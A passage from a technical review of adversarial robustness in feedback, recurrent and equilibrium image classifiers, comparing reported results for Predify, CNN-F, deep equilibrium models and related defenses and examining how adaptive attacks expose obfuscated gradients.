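- The memory term keeps part of the layer's activity from the previous round.
- The error-correction term, weighted by α, uses the squared error ε of this layer's own prediction of the layer below. It moves the layer's activity in the direction that lowers that error.

The image, e₀, and all the weights stay fixed throughout. Choksi and colleagues' default settings are β = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, which leaves 0.1 for memory. Rao and Ballard's 1999 version of the theory has no forward term; Choksi and colleagues added it because it made training more stable.

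The forward term also limits what feedback can undo. Suppose that the layer above makes a perfect prediction, equal to the activity that the clean image would produce. If the forward signal F stays constant and α is zero, repeated updates bring the layer to

e = (β · F + λ · d) / (β + λ)

At the default settings, the layer combines eight parts perturbed forward signal with one part clean prediction, so feedback removes only a ninth of the perturbation's effect on that layer. Reductions in successive layers can compound, but the perturbed image remains the network's input in every round.

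The higher layers' predictions are least likely to be perfect when the network is under attack. Random noise often leaves these layers roughly right, so their predictions pull the lower layers back toward the clean image. But an attacker chooses the perturbation to make the higher layers wrong. These layers may then predict features of the wrong class, and their feedback can strengthen the mistake.

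### CNN-F and self-consistency

Huang and colleagues' design, CNN-F, adds feedback to a convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects features by sliding small filters across an image. It draws on predictive coding but replaces the four-term update with an explicit search for agreement between a label and an image. One round works like this:

1. The first k layers encode the image as a set of features, h.
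2. The remaining layers compute a score for each class, y. The network also records latent variables, z, which store details that the scores leave out, such as which position in each small region had the largest value.
3. A feedback path runs the network's filters in reverse. Starting from y and z, it generates the features g that an image with this interpretation should have.
4. The network moves h part of the way toward g and classifies the result.

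The online update in the last step is

h(t+1) = h(t) + η · (g(t+1) − h(t))

where η is a step size. Setting η to 1 would replace the features outright, but Huang and colleagues found that smaller steps made training easier and the network more robust. The later layers receive a similar correction. Feedback also changes how the forward layers respond. A standard unit passes on positive values and blocks negative ones, whereas a CNN-F unit does the reverse wherever the feedback value is negative.

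The procedure aims at self-consistency. Under the network's internal model of how labels, latent variables and features occur together, each of the three should be the most probable value given the other two:

ŷ = argmax p(y | ĥ, ẑ),  ĥ = argmax p(h | ŷ, ẑ),  ẑ = argmax p(z | ĥ, ŷ)

Huang and colleagues expect familiar clean images to meet these conditions after one forward pass, so feedback has little to change. A perturbed image should violate them and trigger a correction. But the conditions don't include the true label, so a wrong label can also satisfy them if the features and latent variables agree with it. An end-to-end attacker can look for perturbations that lead the network to such a state.

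Unlike Predify, CNN-F does not re-encode the original image in later rounds, so nothing pulls h back toward its perturbed starting point. If g stayed constant, t rounds with step size η would remove a fraction 1 − (1 − η)ᵗ of the difference between h and g. Huang and colleagues used two rounds and a step size of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, which would remove 19% of the difference.

### Accuracy by round on Fashion-MNIST

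Huang and colleagues first trained a small CNN-F on clean images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale pictures of clothing. They attacked it with FGSM and with 40 steps of PGD (PGD-40) at a range of ℓ∞ budgets. Under both attacks, CNN-F was more accurate than the same kind of network without feedback. Training with more rounds improved accuracy under PGD-40. For a model trained with five rounds, accuracy under PGD-40 also rose with the number of rounds used at test time, with larger gains at larger budgets. The paper plots these accuracies but does not tabulate them.

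The rise from round to round shows that feedback can correct wrong first predictions, but the attacks in these tests targeted only the first pass. Huang and colleagues also ran end-to-end attacks, found them weaker, and so reported the first-pass results as the harder test. They say the end-to-end attacks were weaker because CNN-F's activation rules have no exact derivative, which forces the attack to use an approximation, and because the unrolled loop is several times deeper than the plain network.

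Both reasons concern the quality of the attack's gradients. The end-to-end search missed perturbations that are known to exist, as any adaptive attack does when it performs worse than a generic one. Reporting the stronger of the two results was right, but it gives only a loose upper bound on robust accuracy.

### CNN-F's attack results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues combined feedback with adversarial training. They used a fairly small network, WideResNet-40-2, and generated the training attacks with seven steps of PGD against the first pass. Besides the usual classification loss on clean and adversarial images, they penalized the difference between the features that feedback generated for an adversarial image and those of its clean version. The tests used a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the figures are averages over three training runs. CNN-F's output can be either the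 scores from its last round or the average over all rounds.

| Attack and target | Plain CNN | CNN-F, last round | CNN-F, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 79.1% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| PGD, first pass | 42.3% | 48.9% | 48.7% |
| PGD, end-to-end | 42.3% | 49.4% | 55.0% |
| SPSA, first pass | 66.6% | 68.8% | 71.6% |
| SPSA, end-to-end | 66.6% | 51.5% | 58.8% |
| Transfer from the plain CNN | n/a | 66.2% | 67.1% |

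Huang and colleagues summarize each model by its lowest accuracy under any of the attacks, which is 48.9% for CNN-F and 42.3% for the plain CNN. The gain of 6.6 points is much larger than the variation between runs, and clean accuracy hardly changed. On Fashion-MNIST, with adversarial training and a budget of 0.1, the gain was smaller, from 77.1% to 78.3%, or to 79.6% with averaged scores.

The end-to-end rows cast doubt on the CIFAR-10 gain. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) is a gradient-free attack that needs only the classifier's outputs. It picks a random direction v, with every entry +1 or −1, and measures the loss a small distance c to either side of the current image:

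estimated gradient = v · [L(x + c·v) − L(x − c·v)] / (2c)

The average of many such estimates approximates the true gradient. The method is noisy and needs many queries, but it doesn't require differentiating through the loop.

On the plain CNN, exact gradients gave PGD a large advantage, leaving 42.3% accuracy compared with 66.6% under SPSA. On CNN-F, PGD gained nothing from targeting the whole loop. Accuracy was 49.4% under the end-to-end attack and 48.9% under the first-pass attack, and with averaged scores the end-to-end attack left accuracy 6.3 points higher. The same change of target made SPSA much stronger, cutting accuracy from 68.8% to 51.5%.

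This pattern suggests that the gradients PGD computed through the loop were misleading. The final prediction evidently has weaknesses that the first pass does not share, because SPSA found them once it measured the right output. PGD targeted the same output and used more information, so it should have exploited them at least as well relative to its first-pass result. The most likely obstacle is the approximate derivative of the activation rules, made worse by the depth of the loop. CNN-F therefore probably has obfuscated gradients. Repeating the attack with better gradients would test this inference from the table.

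PGD beat SPSA by 24 points on the plain CNN, but by only 2 points on the full CNN-F loop. If accurate gradients gave PGD the same 24-point advantage on the loop, end-to-end PGD would reduce CNN-F's accuracy to about 27%, far below the plain CNN's 42.3%. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure could be quite different because the advantage may not carry over. SPSA may work unusually well on CNN-F because feedback amplifies small changes in the input, which would make random probes more informative. Such amplification would itself be a weakness in the defense, and CNN-F was already 15 points less accurate than the plain CNN under end-to-end SPSA.

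The problem is clearer in other versions of the model. When Huang and colleagues had feedback reconstruct features from an earlier layer and averaged the scores, accuracy was 67.4% under end-to-end PGD and 45.6% under first-pass PGD. When they put more weight on clean images during training, the figures were 68.8% and 44.6%. They suggest preferring such models if the attacker has no access to the intermediate outputs, since that attacker can only attack end to end. That scenario does not fit PGD, because anyone who can compute gradients through every round has the weights and can therefore attack the first pass too.

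It is also unclear how much of the 6.6-point gain comes from revision, because the table gives CNN-F's accuracy only after feedback. The extra training loss could have made the first pass more robust, in which case a static classifier could get the same benefit without the feedback loop. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020) praised the model but criticized the paper for comparing CNN-F only with a plain CNN, and asked how it would compare with networks designed for robustness.

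### Predify under noise and under attack

Choksi and colleagues separate the effect of feedback from that of training more cleanly. They froze the weights of two networks already trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, and trained only the added feedback connections to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above. Before the first round of revision, the augmented network therefore gives the same answers as the original, and any later change comes from the feedback.

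With random noise added to the images, 15 rounds of feedback had mixed effects:

| Noise level (standard deviation) | VGG16, before → after | EfficientNetB0, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 71.6% → 71.5% | 77.3% → 75.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.6% → 38.6% | 57.7% → 56.2% |
| 0.75 | 16.7% → 18.5% | 37.1% → 41.1% |
| 1.0 | 5.6% → 7.1% | 17.0% → 23.6% |

Feedback helped EfficientNetB0 most where its first pass was least accurate and reduced its accuracy where the first pass was fairly good, as one would expect when there are few errors left to correct. With the default settings, feedback also did not improve the average score over the 19 corruptions in the version of ImageNet-C that Choksi and colleagues used. The average improved only after they tuned the weights of the update terms on noisy images.

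For the adversarial tests, Choksi and colleagues chose 1,000 ImageNet images that each network classified correctly in every round. They used targeted attacks, which succeed only if the classifier gives one particular wrong label. Under the ℓ∞ norm, they used the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without a random start. Under the ℓ2 norm, they used PGD with a random start. They also attacked EfficientNetB0 on 100 images with HopSkipJump, a gradient-free attack that uses only the predicted label. They kept each image's target label the same in every round and compared the attacks' success rates across rounds. This indicates that they attacked each round's output separately, so the attacks took into account the feedback up to that point.

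Across a range of perturbation budgets, attacks succeeded less often on average in later rounds, with some reversals. Choksi and colleagues describe the improvement as a slight shift in the curves of success rate against budget, meaning that fooling the network took a slightly larger perturbation. They say the networks remain far from the best adversarial defenses and suggest adding adversarial training.

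Even this small gain is uncertain. Gradient attacks may succeed less often in later rounds because the network has become more robust or because the gradient has to pass through more computation. HopSkipJump avoids that problem, but a success rate measured on 100 images can have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. The test also included only images that were classified correctly in every round, so it left out clean images that feedback itself would have caused the network to misclassify. A targeted attack counts as a failure when it produces any wrong label other than the chosen one, so the results don't measure robust accuracy in the usual sense.

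### Which part of the feedback helps

Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021), in *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, tested the terms of the same kind of update separately. For the adversarial experiment, they trained a network with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and set the weights of the terms by hand. They ran targeted ℓ∞ PGD and BIM attacks on the network unrolled for ten rounds, so the attacks went through the feedback. They measured the median perturbation size needed to fool each version, rather than fixing the size in advance, and reported the results as a bar chart.

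Versions with stronger top-down feedback required larger perturbations to fool than the forward network did. Adding error correction left the forward network's robustness about the same and slightly reduced the robustness of a network with feedback. Alamia and colleagues suggest that prediction errors emphasize the perturbation, because the feedback connections were trained only on clean images and cannot account for it.

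The formula for the settled state fits this ordering. In one of their feedback versions, the forward, feedback and memory terms have equal weight, so a perfect prediction would remove half of the perturbation's effect on a layer. In another, the feedback weight is 0.5 and the forward weight is 0.3, so a perfect prediction would remove 62.5%. Both are far more than the one-ninth that Predify's default settings allow. A separate test would be needed to measure how much such strong feedback harms performance on clean images.

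The experiment also partly tests whether passing gradients through repeated rounds weakens the attacks. Alamia and colleagues unrolled every version for the same number of rounds to keep depth constant. In the purely forward version, each round is independent of the previous one, so the gradient in effect passes through a single forward computation. The version with only error correction carries information from round to round, yet it was no harder to fool than the forward network. Passing gradients through ten rounds therefore does not automatically make these attacks fail. It could still weaken them when the feedback is strong, and the adversarial experiment did not include a gradient-free attack to rule this out.

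Alamia and colleagues found much larger benefits with random noise. When they optimized the weights of the terms separately for each layer of EfficientNetB0, feedback raised accuracy by more than 20 points under the strongest Gaussian noise. The best weights relied more on top-down feedback as noise increased, mostly in the early layers. But they optimized the weights separately for each type and level of noise, and a defender does not know in advance what perturbation an attacker will use. When they used ResNet18 with one set of weights for all layers, still tuned to each noise type and level, the gains were consistent but marginal.

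Other studies report benefits from feedback. *Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that VGG16 became more robust to noise, occlusion and adversarial attacks after fine-tuning with recurrent feedback. *Deep Recurrence for Dynamical Segmentation Models* (2025) added predictive feedback to U-Net, a network that labels every pixel of an image, and found that it handled noisy images better than the version without feedback. The evidence that feedback improves robustness to noise is thus fairly consistent across architectures, but noise does not adapt to the network.

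### A predictive coding network beside the classifier

Feedback can also run in a network separate from the classifier. *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding* (Ganjidoost and Orchard, 2024) uses a trained predictive coding network (PCnet) to repair attacked images before an ordinary classifier labels them. The PCnet first holds the image fixed while its internal activity settles. It then lets the pixels change too, and runs until the total prediction error stops falling. The method is a form of purification and does not require access to the classifier.

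They tested it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for a very small perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. All four targeted the classifier, not the PCnet. The table gives the error rate of their convolutional classifier on attacked images, counting only images that the PCnet had classified correctly before the attack.

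| Data and attack | Error before repair | Error after repair |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, C&W | 74.0% | 11.6% |
| MNIST, average of FGSM, BIM and PGD | 22.4% | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 99.96% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10, average of FGSM, BIM and PGD | 76.1% | 53.2% |

The repair worked well against C&W but much less well against the other attacks. Ganjidoost and Orchard call the method ineffective against FGSM, PGD and BIM and leave the reason for future work. A likely explanation is that C&W, like AutoAttack, leaves the image just beyond the decision boundary, where almost any change may move it back across. Their comparison supports this, since blurring the attacked images also improved accuracy, though usually by less than the PCnet did.

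The budget for the other three attacks was probably small as well. The paper gives it as ε = 0.75 but elsewhere gives an ε of about 0.78%, so 0.75 is most likely a percentage of the pixel range. That would be about 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget on CIFAR-10. If it were 75% of the range, an attacker could turn every image gray, and the undefended error rate on MNIST would be far above the reported 22.4%.

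The paper's abstract reports improvements in robustness of about 82% on MNIST and 65% on CIFAR-10. These figures match the recovery rates on successful C&W attacks, averaged over the two classifiers (81% and 84% on MNIST, 48% and 83% on CIFAR-10). The figures exclude cases that repair made worse, which Ganjidoost and Orchard also observed. On MNIST images that the PCnet had misclassified before the attack, the convolutional classifier's average error under FGSM, BIM and PGD was 37.1% before repair and 37.2% after it, so repair introduced about as many errors as it corrected.

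Images of that kind are the majority on CIFAR-10, where the PCnet's own test accuracy was only 22.6%. Repair still helped on them, lowering the average error under the same three attacks from 78.1% to 59.8%. But an attacker who knew about the PCnet could target the repaired image directly, and a natural first choice would be BPDA with the identity function in place of the PCnet on the backward pass.

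### Recurrent networks in 2026

*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) tests recurrence without predictive coding in RAFT, a network that estimates motion in video and refines its estimate over a chosen number of steps. The C&W attack succeeded less and less often as the number of steps increased. Accuracy under PGD was similar with one and six steps and substantially higher with twelve. The paper calls recurrent refinement a candidate for improving robustness to white-box attacks. More steps also lengthen the gradient's path, so the same caution applies as with Predify.

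The paper's main model, FlyNet, follows the wiring of a fly's visual system. Under every adversarial attack, it was the least robust of the three models compared, so copying a biological circuit does not guarantee robustness. FlyNet also had the fewest free parameters and used the most local information, which may explain the result.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher score on CIFAR-10. The network has three blocks of artificial oscillators, which are units with rotating states that pull their neighbors' states toward alignment. Each block starts from random values and updates its state three times. The network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another before it learns the labels. This resembles predictive coding more in name than in mechanism, because higher layers don't send predictions to lower ones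 during classification.

The network classified 86.8% of clean images correctly. Without adversarial training, its accuracy was 76.6% under a version of AutoAttack for randomized models, with EoT over 20 runs and a budget of 8/255, slightly above the static record of 75.28%. But PGD images computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 and transferred to the oscillator network reduced its accuracy to 70.6%, so its robust accuracy is at most that, which is below the record. Athalye and colleagues list a transfer attack that is stronger than a white-box attack as a sign of bad gradients. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the accuracy further.

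Accuracy was 81.8% under Square Attack, higher than under the gradient attacks, and it fell steadily as PGD took more steps. Both results had looked reassuring, and only the transfer attack exposed the problem. The transfer attack also lowers the estimated benefit of the predictive training. Under AutoAttack, that training appeared to raise robust accuracy by 11.7 points, from 65.0% to 76.6%, but under the transfer attack the gain was only 3.5 points, from 67.1% to 70.6%.

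Updating each block's state five times instead of three lowered this network's clean accuracy to 65.4% and its accuracy under AutoAttack to 54.1%. Changing the oscillators from two dimensions to four raised clean accuracy to 92.1% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two-dimensional oscillators are too tightly coupled for single features to follow the attacker's gradient. The two-dimensional version could also appear more robust partly because it gives attackers worse gradients. The same transfer attack on both versions would help separate the two explanations, since it does not need gradients from either.

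## Networks that settle into a stable state

The feedback networks described so far stop after a preset number of rounds, even if another round would change the answer. Other networks keep revising until their internal state stops changing, then read the label from that state. The final state is meant to act as an attractor, so that further computation undoes any small disturbance. This works when the disturbance affects only the state, but an attacker changes the image, which moves the attractor.

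### Deep equilibrium models

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ), a design that Bai and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces a stack of layers with one function F. The function takes the current state z and the image x and returns a new state. The network's representation of the image is the fixed point z*, the state that F leaves unchanged:

z* = F(z*, x)

An ordinary output layer turns z* into class scores. The simplest way to find z* is to start from zero and apply F repeatedly. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) describes the usual stopping rule, which ends the loop when two successive states differ by less than a preset tolerance. Most systems instead use faster equation solvers, such as Broyden's method.

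*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that the loop reaches z* from any starting state if F is a contraction, meaning that for a given image it always brings two states closer together by at least a constant factor. Ordinary DEQs are not guaranteed to have this property.

An attacker can compute a gradient without storing the rounds. Let J be the matrix of partial derivatives of F with respect to z at the fixed point, and I the identity matrix. Differentiating both sides of the fixed-point equation gives

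gradient at the input = (∂F/∂x)ᵀ (I − Jᵀ)⁻¹ ∇L(z*)

For a contraction, the inverse equals the sum I + Jᵀ + (Jᵀ)² + ⋯, with one term for each step at which the image entered the loop. The first term contains no product of derivatives, so settling does not by itself make the gradient vanish. In a loop that uses the image only as its starting state, by contrast, a long product of small derivatives can shrink the gradient to zero. But the formula is exact only at a true fixed point, which caused problems when researchers attacked these models.

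### How far the fixed point can move

Suppose that F has Lipschitz constants a in z and b in x. Changing the state by some distance then changes F's output by at most a times that distance, and changing the image changes it by at most b times the distance. Let a be below 1, which makes F a contraction, and let z′ be the fixed point for the perturbed image x′. Then

‖z′ − z*‖ = ‖F(z′, x′) − F(z*, x)‖ ≤ a · ‖z′ − z*‖ + b · ‖x′ − x‖

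and therefore

‖z′ − z*‖ ≤ b/(1 − a) · ‖x′ − x‖

With a = 0.9 and b = 1, the fixed point can move up to 10 times as far as the image. After one step from a fixed start, the state can move at most as far as the image. After t steps, the bound is b(1 + a + ⋯ + aᵗ⁻¹) times the image's movement, which is about 4.1 times after five steps and 6.5 times after ten.

Each step multiplies an error in the starting state by a, so with a = 0.9, 44 steps remove more than 99% of it. But the perturbed image enters at every step and adds a new error before the old ones have faded.

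This is only an upper bound, so it does not show that iteration must reduce robustness. The scalar loop F(z, x) = 0.9z + x settles at 10x, which reaches the bound. The loop F(z, x) = −0.9z + x has the same two constants but settles at x/1.9. When x changes, this fixed point moves only about half as far as the state reached after one step from zero.

The distance also matters only relative to the distance between classes. The first loop multiplies every difference by ten, including the differences between clean images, so a classifier with a threshold ten times as high makes the same decisions as before. Iteration reduces robustness if it amplifies the attacker's changes more than the features that separate the classes, and increases robustness if it amplifies them less. We cannot tell from the two constants which of these happens.

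### Disturbing the state and disturbing the input

Experiments on looped language models, which apply the same block of layers several times for each word they generate, show that the effect of a disturbance depends greatly on where it enters. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such models. Three use "re-read" loops, which start from a random state and receive the prompt again at every step. The other five use "carry" loops, which use the prompt only to set the starting state. The researchers added random noise to the state at the last position of the prompt, before the loop began.

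When the noise was four times the size of the state, every carry model produced only broken or unrelated text. The re-read models gave broken answers, fluent answers and refusals at about their usual rates even when the noise was fifty times the size of the state. Olszowiec and colleagues point out that the re-read models learn to reach their answer from a random start, and that the noise leaves the prompt intact. In the carry models, the state holds the only copy of the prompt, so the noise damages it.

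Like the re-read models, a DEQ receives the image at every step. This protects it from noise in its starting state, but an adversarial perturbation alters the image itself, so the loop receives the altered image at every step.

Some recent classifiers use carry loops instead. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) describes an image classifier that applies one transformer block repeatedly without receiving the image again. In *Same path, different walk*, Olszowiec, Byra and colleagues (2026) found that this design matched the accuracy of a standard transformer on heart recordings with 8.9 times fewer parameters. These results show that a loop can replace a stack of layers on ordinary data, but not whether it can resist an attack.

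*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports attacks on a looped classifier that works with both images and text. The classifier beat competing methods on photographs of pets and textures under two of AutoAttack's component attacks, at perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. These comparisons are between different methods, so they don't show how much of the advantage comes from the loop.

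### White-box attacks on deep equilibrium models

The most thorough test of the attractor idea is Yang, Pang and Liu's *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (2023). They first trained a DEQ on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. It classified 92.5% of clean images correctly but none under a ten-step PGD attack, so the fixed point gave it no protection.

They then trained DEQs adversarially at a budget of 8/255 and computed the gradients in two ways. One used the exact formula above. The other, unrolling, took a few extra steps from the solver's final state and differentiated through them as in an ordinary network.

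With only eight solver steps, the model trained with the exact formula never reached a fixed point. At every step, applying F once more would still have changed the state by more than 75% of the size of F's output. The formula therefore gave a gradient for an equilibrium that did not exist, with these results for the same network:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.24% |
| PGD with the exact formula, 10 steps | 79.97% |
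| PGD with the exact formula, 1,000 steps | 80.10% |
| PGD with unrolling, 10 steps | 37.07% |
| PGD with unrolling, 1,000 steps | 36.39% |
| Square Attack | 5.95% |

The first two attacks raised accuracy slightly, which a working attack would not do. The gradient-free Square Attack found errors on nearly every image. An evaluator who used only the standard gradient would have reported about 80% robust accuracy for this network, above the current record for static classifiers.

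Either allowing more solver steps or training with unrolled gradients restored the fixed point, but another misleading result remained. Under standard PGD, labels read from intermediate states were more accurate than those read from the final state. This suggested that stopping the solver early, before the perturbation had its full effect, could be a defense that requires little compute.

The intermediate states looked robust because the attack did not target them. Standard PGD takes its gradient at the final state, and both methods of computing that gradient bypass the solver's path. The attack is therefore in effect a transfer attack on any earlier state. Yang and colleagues estimated gradients for the intermediate states too, either by updating an estimate alongside each solver step or by unrolling a few steps from an intermediate state. They also tried averaging these gradients over the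 whole path, much as Croce and colleagues did against consistency-based purification.

The table shows accuracy under ten-step PGD. Where there were several versions of an attack, it gives the lowest result.

| Training gradient and state used | Clean | Attack on the final state | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact formula, early state | 86.98% | 73.93% | 12.44% |
| Exact formula, final state | 73.51% | 36.70% | 36.70% |
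| Unrolling, early state | 79.57% | 51.90% | 29.38% |
| Unrolling, final state | 78.03% | 42.67% | 42.67% |

When the attack targeted the early states, they were less robust than the final state in both models. In the first model, accuracy with early stopping fell by more than 61 points. A larger DEQ gave the opposite result, so it is unclear whether settling improves robustness. Its lowest accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack was 48.9% for an early state and 44.0% for the final one. These comparisons also do not separate the effect of settling from that of training, which aimed to make the final state accurate.

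The best defense that Yang and colleagues found was to average the states along the solver's path and classify the average. They compared two DEQs defended in this way with adversarially trained static networks of the same size:

| Network | Parameters | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (static) | 10 million | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| DEQ-Large | 10 million | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
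| WideResNet-34-10 (static) | 48 million | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| DEQ-XL | 48 million | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |

Yang and colleagues call the DEQs competitive and sometimes slightly more robust, which is true of DEQ-XL under AutoAttack alone. When each network is judged by its lowest accuracy under either attack, both DEQs score slightly below the static networks (47.1% against 48.5%, and 51.7% against 52.2%). Their clean accuracy is also lower, by 2.9 and 4.9 points.

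The DEQs' accuracy figures are probably looser upper bounds than the static networks' figures. AutoAttack is normally stronger than PGD, as it was on both static networks, but ten steps of PGD lowered both DEQs' accuracy more. Yang and colleagues attribute this to AutoAttack overfitting to approximate gradients, so an attack with better gradients might lower the DEQs' accuracy further.

### Equilibrium propagation

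A DEQ applies one function to the whole state. In a network trained by equilibrium propagation, a method that Scellier and Bengio introduced in 2017, neighboring layers instead influence each other until they reach a balance. Connections run in both directions, and an energy function Φ measures how well the layers' activities fit the connections between them. With the image held fixed, the network repeatedly replaces its state s by

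s(t+1) = ∂Φ/∂s(t)

which gives each middle layer a combination of signals from the layers below and above. The network reads its answer from the state in which these updates no longer change anything.

Training also uses settled states. The network first settles freely, then settles twice more with a small extra term that pushes the output toward the correct label in one run and away from it in the other. The difference between the last two states determines the weight changes. The change to each weight depends only on the two layers that weight connects, which makes the method attractive for brain-inspired hardware.

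Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, tested such networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. They used PGD, the C&W attack, Square Attack and AutoAttack. For comparison, they used a similar convolutional network with standard training, adversarially trained versions of that network, and a vision transformer. These are the CIFAR-100 results under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget:

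| Network | Clean | 1/255 | 3/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, standard training | 67% | 38% | 15% | 7% |
| Vision transformer | 59% | 35% | 15% | 7% |
| Equilibrium propagation | 64% | 51% | 27% | 6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 51% | 17% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 budget 1.0 | 56% | 57% | 51% | 26% |

At small budgets, the settling network was clearly more robust than the networks with standard training. This advantage was gone at 8/255, where the better adversarially trained network was more than four times as accurate. For CIFAR-10, the paper reports the same four accuracies for the settling network under ℓ2 PGD and ℓ∞ AutoAttack, although the budgets are not equivalent. One set may be a copying error, so the CIFAR-100 results are safer evidence.

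Mansingh and colleagues conclude that the settling network is nearly as robust as adversarially trained networks, partly because its accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over all attacks and strengths, was 44%, compared with 45% and 46% for the adversarially trained networks. That average includes weak attacks, such as Square Attack at 1/255, which barely changed the settling network's accuracy. It also includes C&W, the attack under which the settling network did best. C&W has no fixed budget, so an image that keeps its correct label may reflect the attack's penalty on large changes, or a search that got stuck. A defender should care more about accuracy under the worst attack at a stated budget than about this average.

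They also checked whether settling had hidden the gradient. They reasoned that if it had, PGD would be less effective when the network ran for more iterations. Instead, accuracy under PGD fell with more iterations and stopped changing after about 60 or 70. This is good evidence against vanishing gradients, at least over that range.

It is less clear what the check implies about settling itself, because the paper's description fits two readings. If Mansingh and colleagues computed each attack on a shorter loop and tested it on the fully settled network, the early attacks were weaker simply because they targeted the wrong state. If they used the same number of iterations for the attack and the test, the network became less robust as it settled. Under either reading, the results don't show that extra iterations repaired the attacked images.

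### Extra iterations in sparse inference

Research on sparse coding offers more direct support for iteration. Sparse coding represents an input as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set. For one layer, with the patterns as the columns of a matrix B, the task is to find non-negative activities w that minimize

½‖x − Bw‖² + λ‖w‖₁

The first term penalizes errors in reconstructing the input, and the second penalizes activity. An ordinary network layer can approximate the solution in one step. Extra iterations improve this estimate by comparing the reconstruction Bw with the input and correcting w. In *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, Cazenavette, Murdock and Lucey (2020) solved for all layers together, so that each layer also receives feedback from the layers after it.

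*Reframing Neural Networks* (Murdock, Cazenavette and Lucey, 2021) reports that extra iterations reduced the error rate on attacked images while hardly changing it on clean ones. Networks with skip connections, which carry signals past one or more layers, improved after only a few iterations. Networks without them needed more, probably because feedback takes several iterations to travel through the layers. The paper plots the results without listing the accuracies.

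The only attack tested was FGSM, on CIFAR-10, so the extra iterations may just have made the gradient less useful for finding adversarial inputs, without removing those inputs.

It is also unclear whether settling produced the gain. Cazenavette and colleagues found that the reconstruction error rose over the last few iterations, however many were run. They explain that the network had learned step sizes that helped classification but did not guarantee a better reconstruction. By the end, the iterations were therefore moving away from the best solution to the sparse coding problem, so the gain cannot come simply from getting closer to it.

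### A stable neural ODE

A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) changes a network's state continuously instead of in separate steps. The network learns a rule for how fast and in which direction the state moves, and a numerical solver follows that rule for a set time. Kang and colleagues (2021) placed a neural ODE layer between a network's feature extractor and its final classification layers. They trained this layer to have stable equilibria, so that nearby starting states move toward the same point.

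In this design, the image's features set only the starting state. Stability can therefore erase small differences between clean and perturbed features, which it cannot do in a DEQ. But the layer needs different equilibria for different classes, and each equilibrium attracts only the states on its side of some boundary. As with the one-number loop, settling within those boundaries adds no robustness by itself, so a stable layer helps only if it puts the boundaries in better places.

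Kang and colleagues reported 57.76% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 53.69% for the adversarially trained network they started from. That gain vanished when Croce and colleagues transferred images from a PGD variant that keeps raising the loss. Robust accuracy fell to 52.2%, below the static network's 53.9%.

The same thing happened with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where the static network's robust accuracy was 59.1%. The stable network's accuracy was 66.8% on transferred AutoAttack images but 58.2% on images from the PGD variant.

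### Closed-loop control

Chen and colleagues (2021) assumed that a network's activations for clean images lie close to a lower-dimensional surface, and that a perturbation pushes activations further from it at each layer. Their defense adds a correction to every layer's output. Before the network makes its prediction, the defense adjusts all the corrections together by gradient descent to bring the activations closer to the surface.

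The original paper reported only 11% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, so Croce and colleagues examined its strongest claim, 50% at 2/255. Because pretrained models were not available, they trained their own, which classified 89.1% of clean images correctly. Under 20 steps of PGD against the underlying network, accuracy was 34.5% with the defense and 0% for the network alone. This reproduced a large part of the reported gain, but under a first-pass attack.

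Chen and colleagues had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because it would have to drive the corrections to zero and differentiate through the optimization that produces them. Croce and colleagues rejected both arguments because an attacker only needs the classifier to output a wrong label, whatever the corrections are, and can approximate the gradient. To approximate it, they ran the actual optimization, treated the resulting corrections as constants, and differentiated through the final forward pass.

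With this gradient, the same 20 steps of PGD reduced accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD reduced it to 5.6%. Including the corrections in the attack caused most of the drop, and the better search method added only 3.9 points. The defense still improved on a network with no robustness, but at a quarter of the usual budget and with 59 times the computation.

The defense has the same gap as CNN-F's self-consistency, because activations can lie near the surface and still belong to the wrong class.

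### Attacks on running time

A network that runs until it settles takes longer on some images than on others, so an attacker can also target its running time. Suppose that the first step changes the state by 1 and the solver stops when a step changes it by less than 0.001. If each step shrinks the change by a factor of 0.5, the solver needs about 10 further steps. At 0.9 it needs 66, and at 0.99 it needs 688, so a small difference in this factor can multiply the running time.

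To create a slow input, an attacker can use PGD with a different objective. Let n be the number of steps after which clean images usually settle. The attacker runs the loop for n steps and looks for a perturbation within the budget that maximizes the remaining change:

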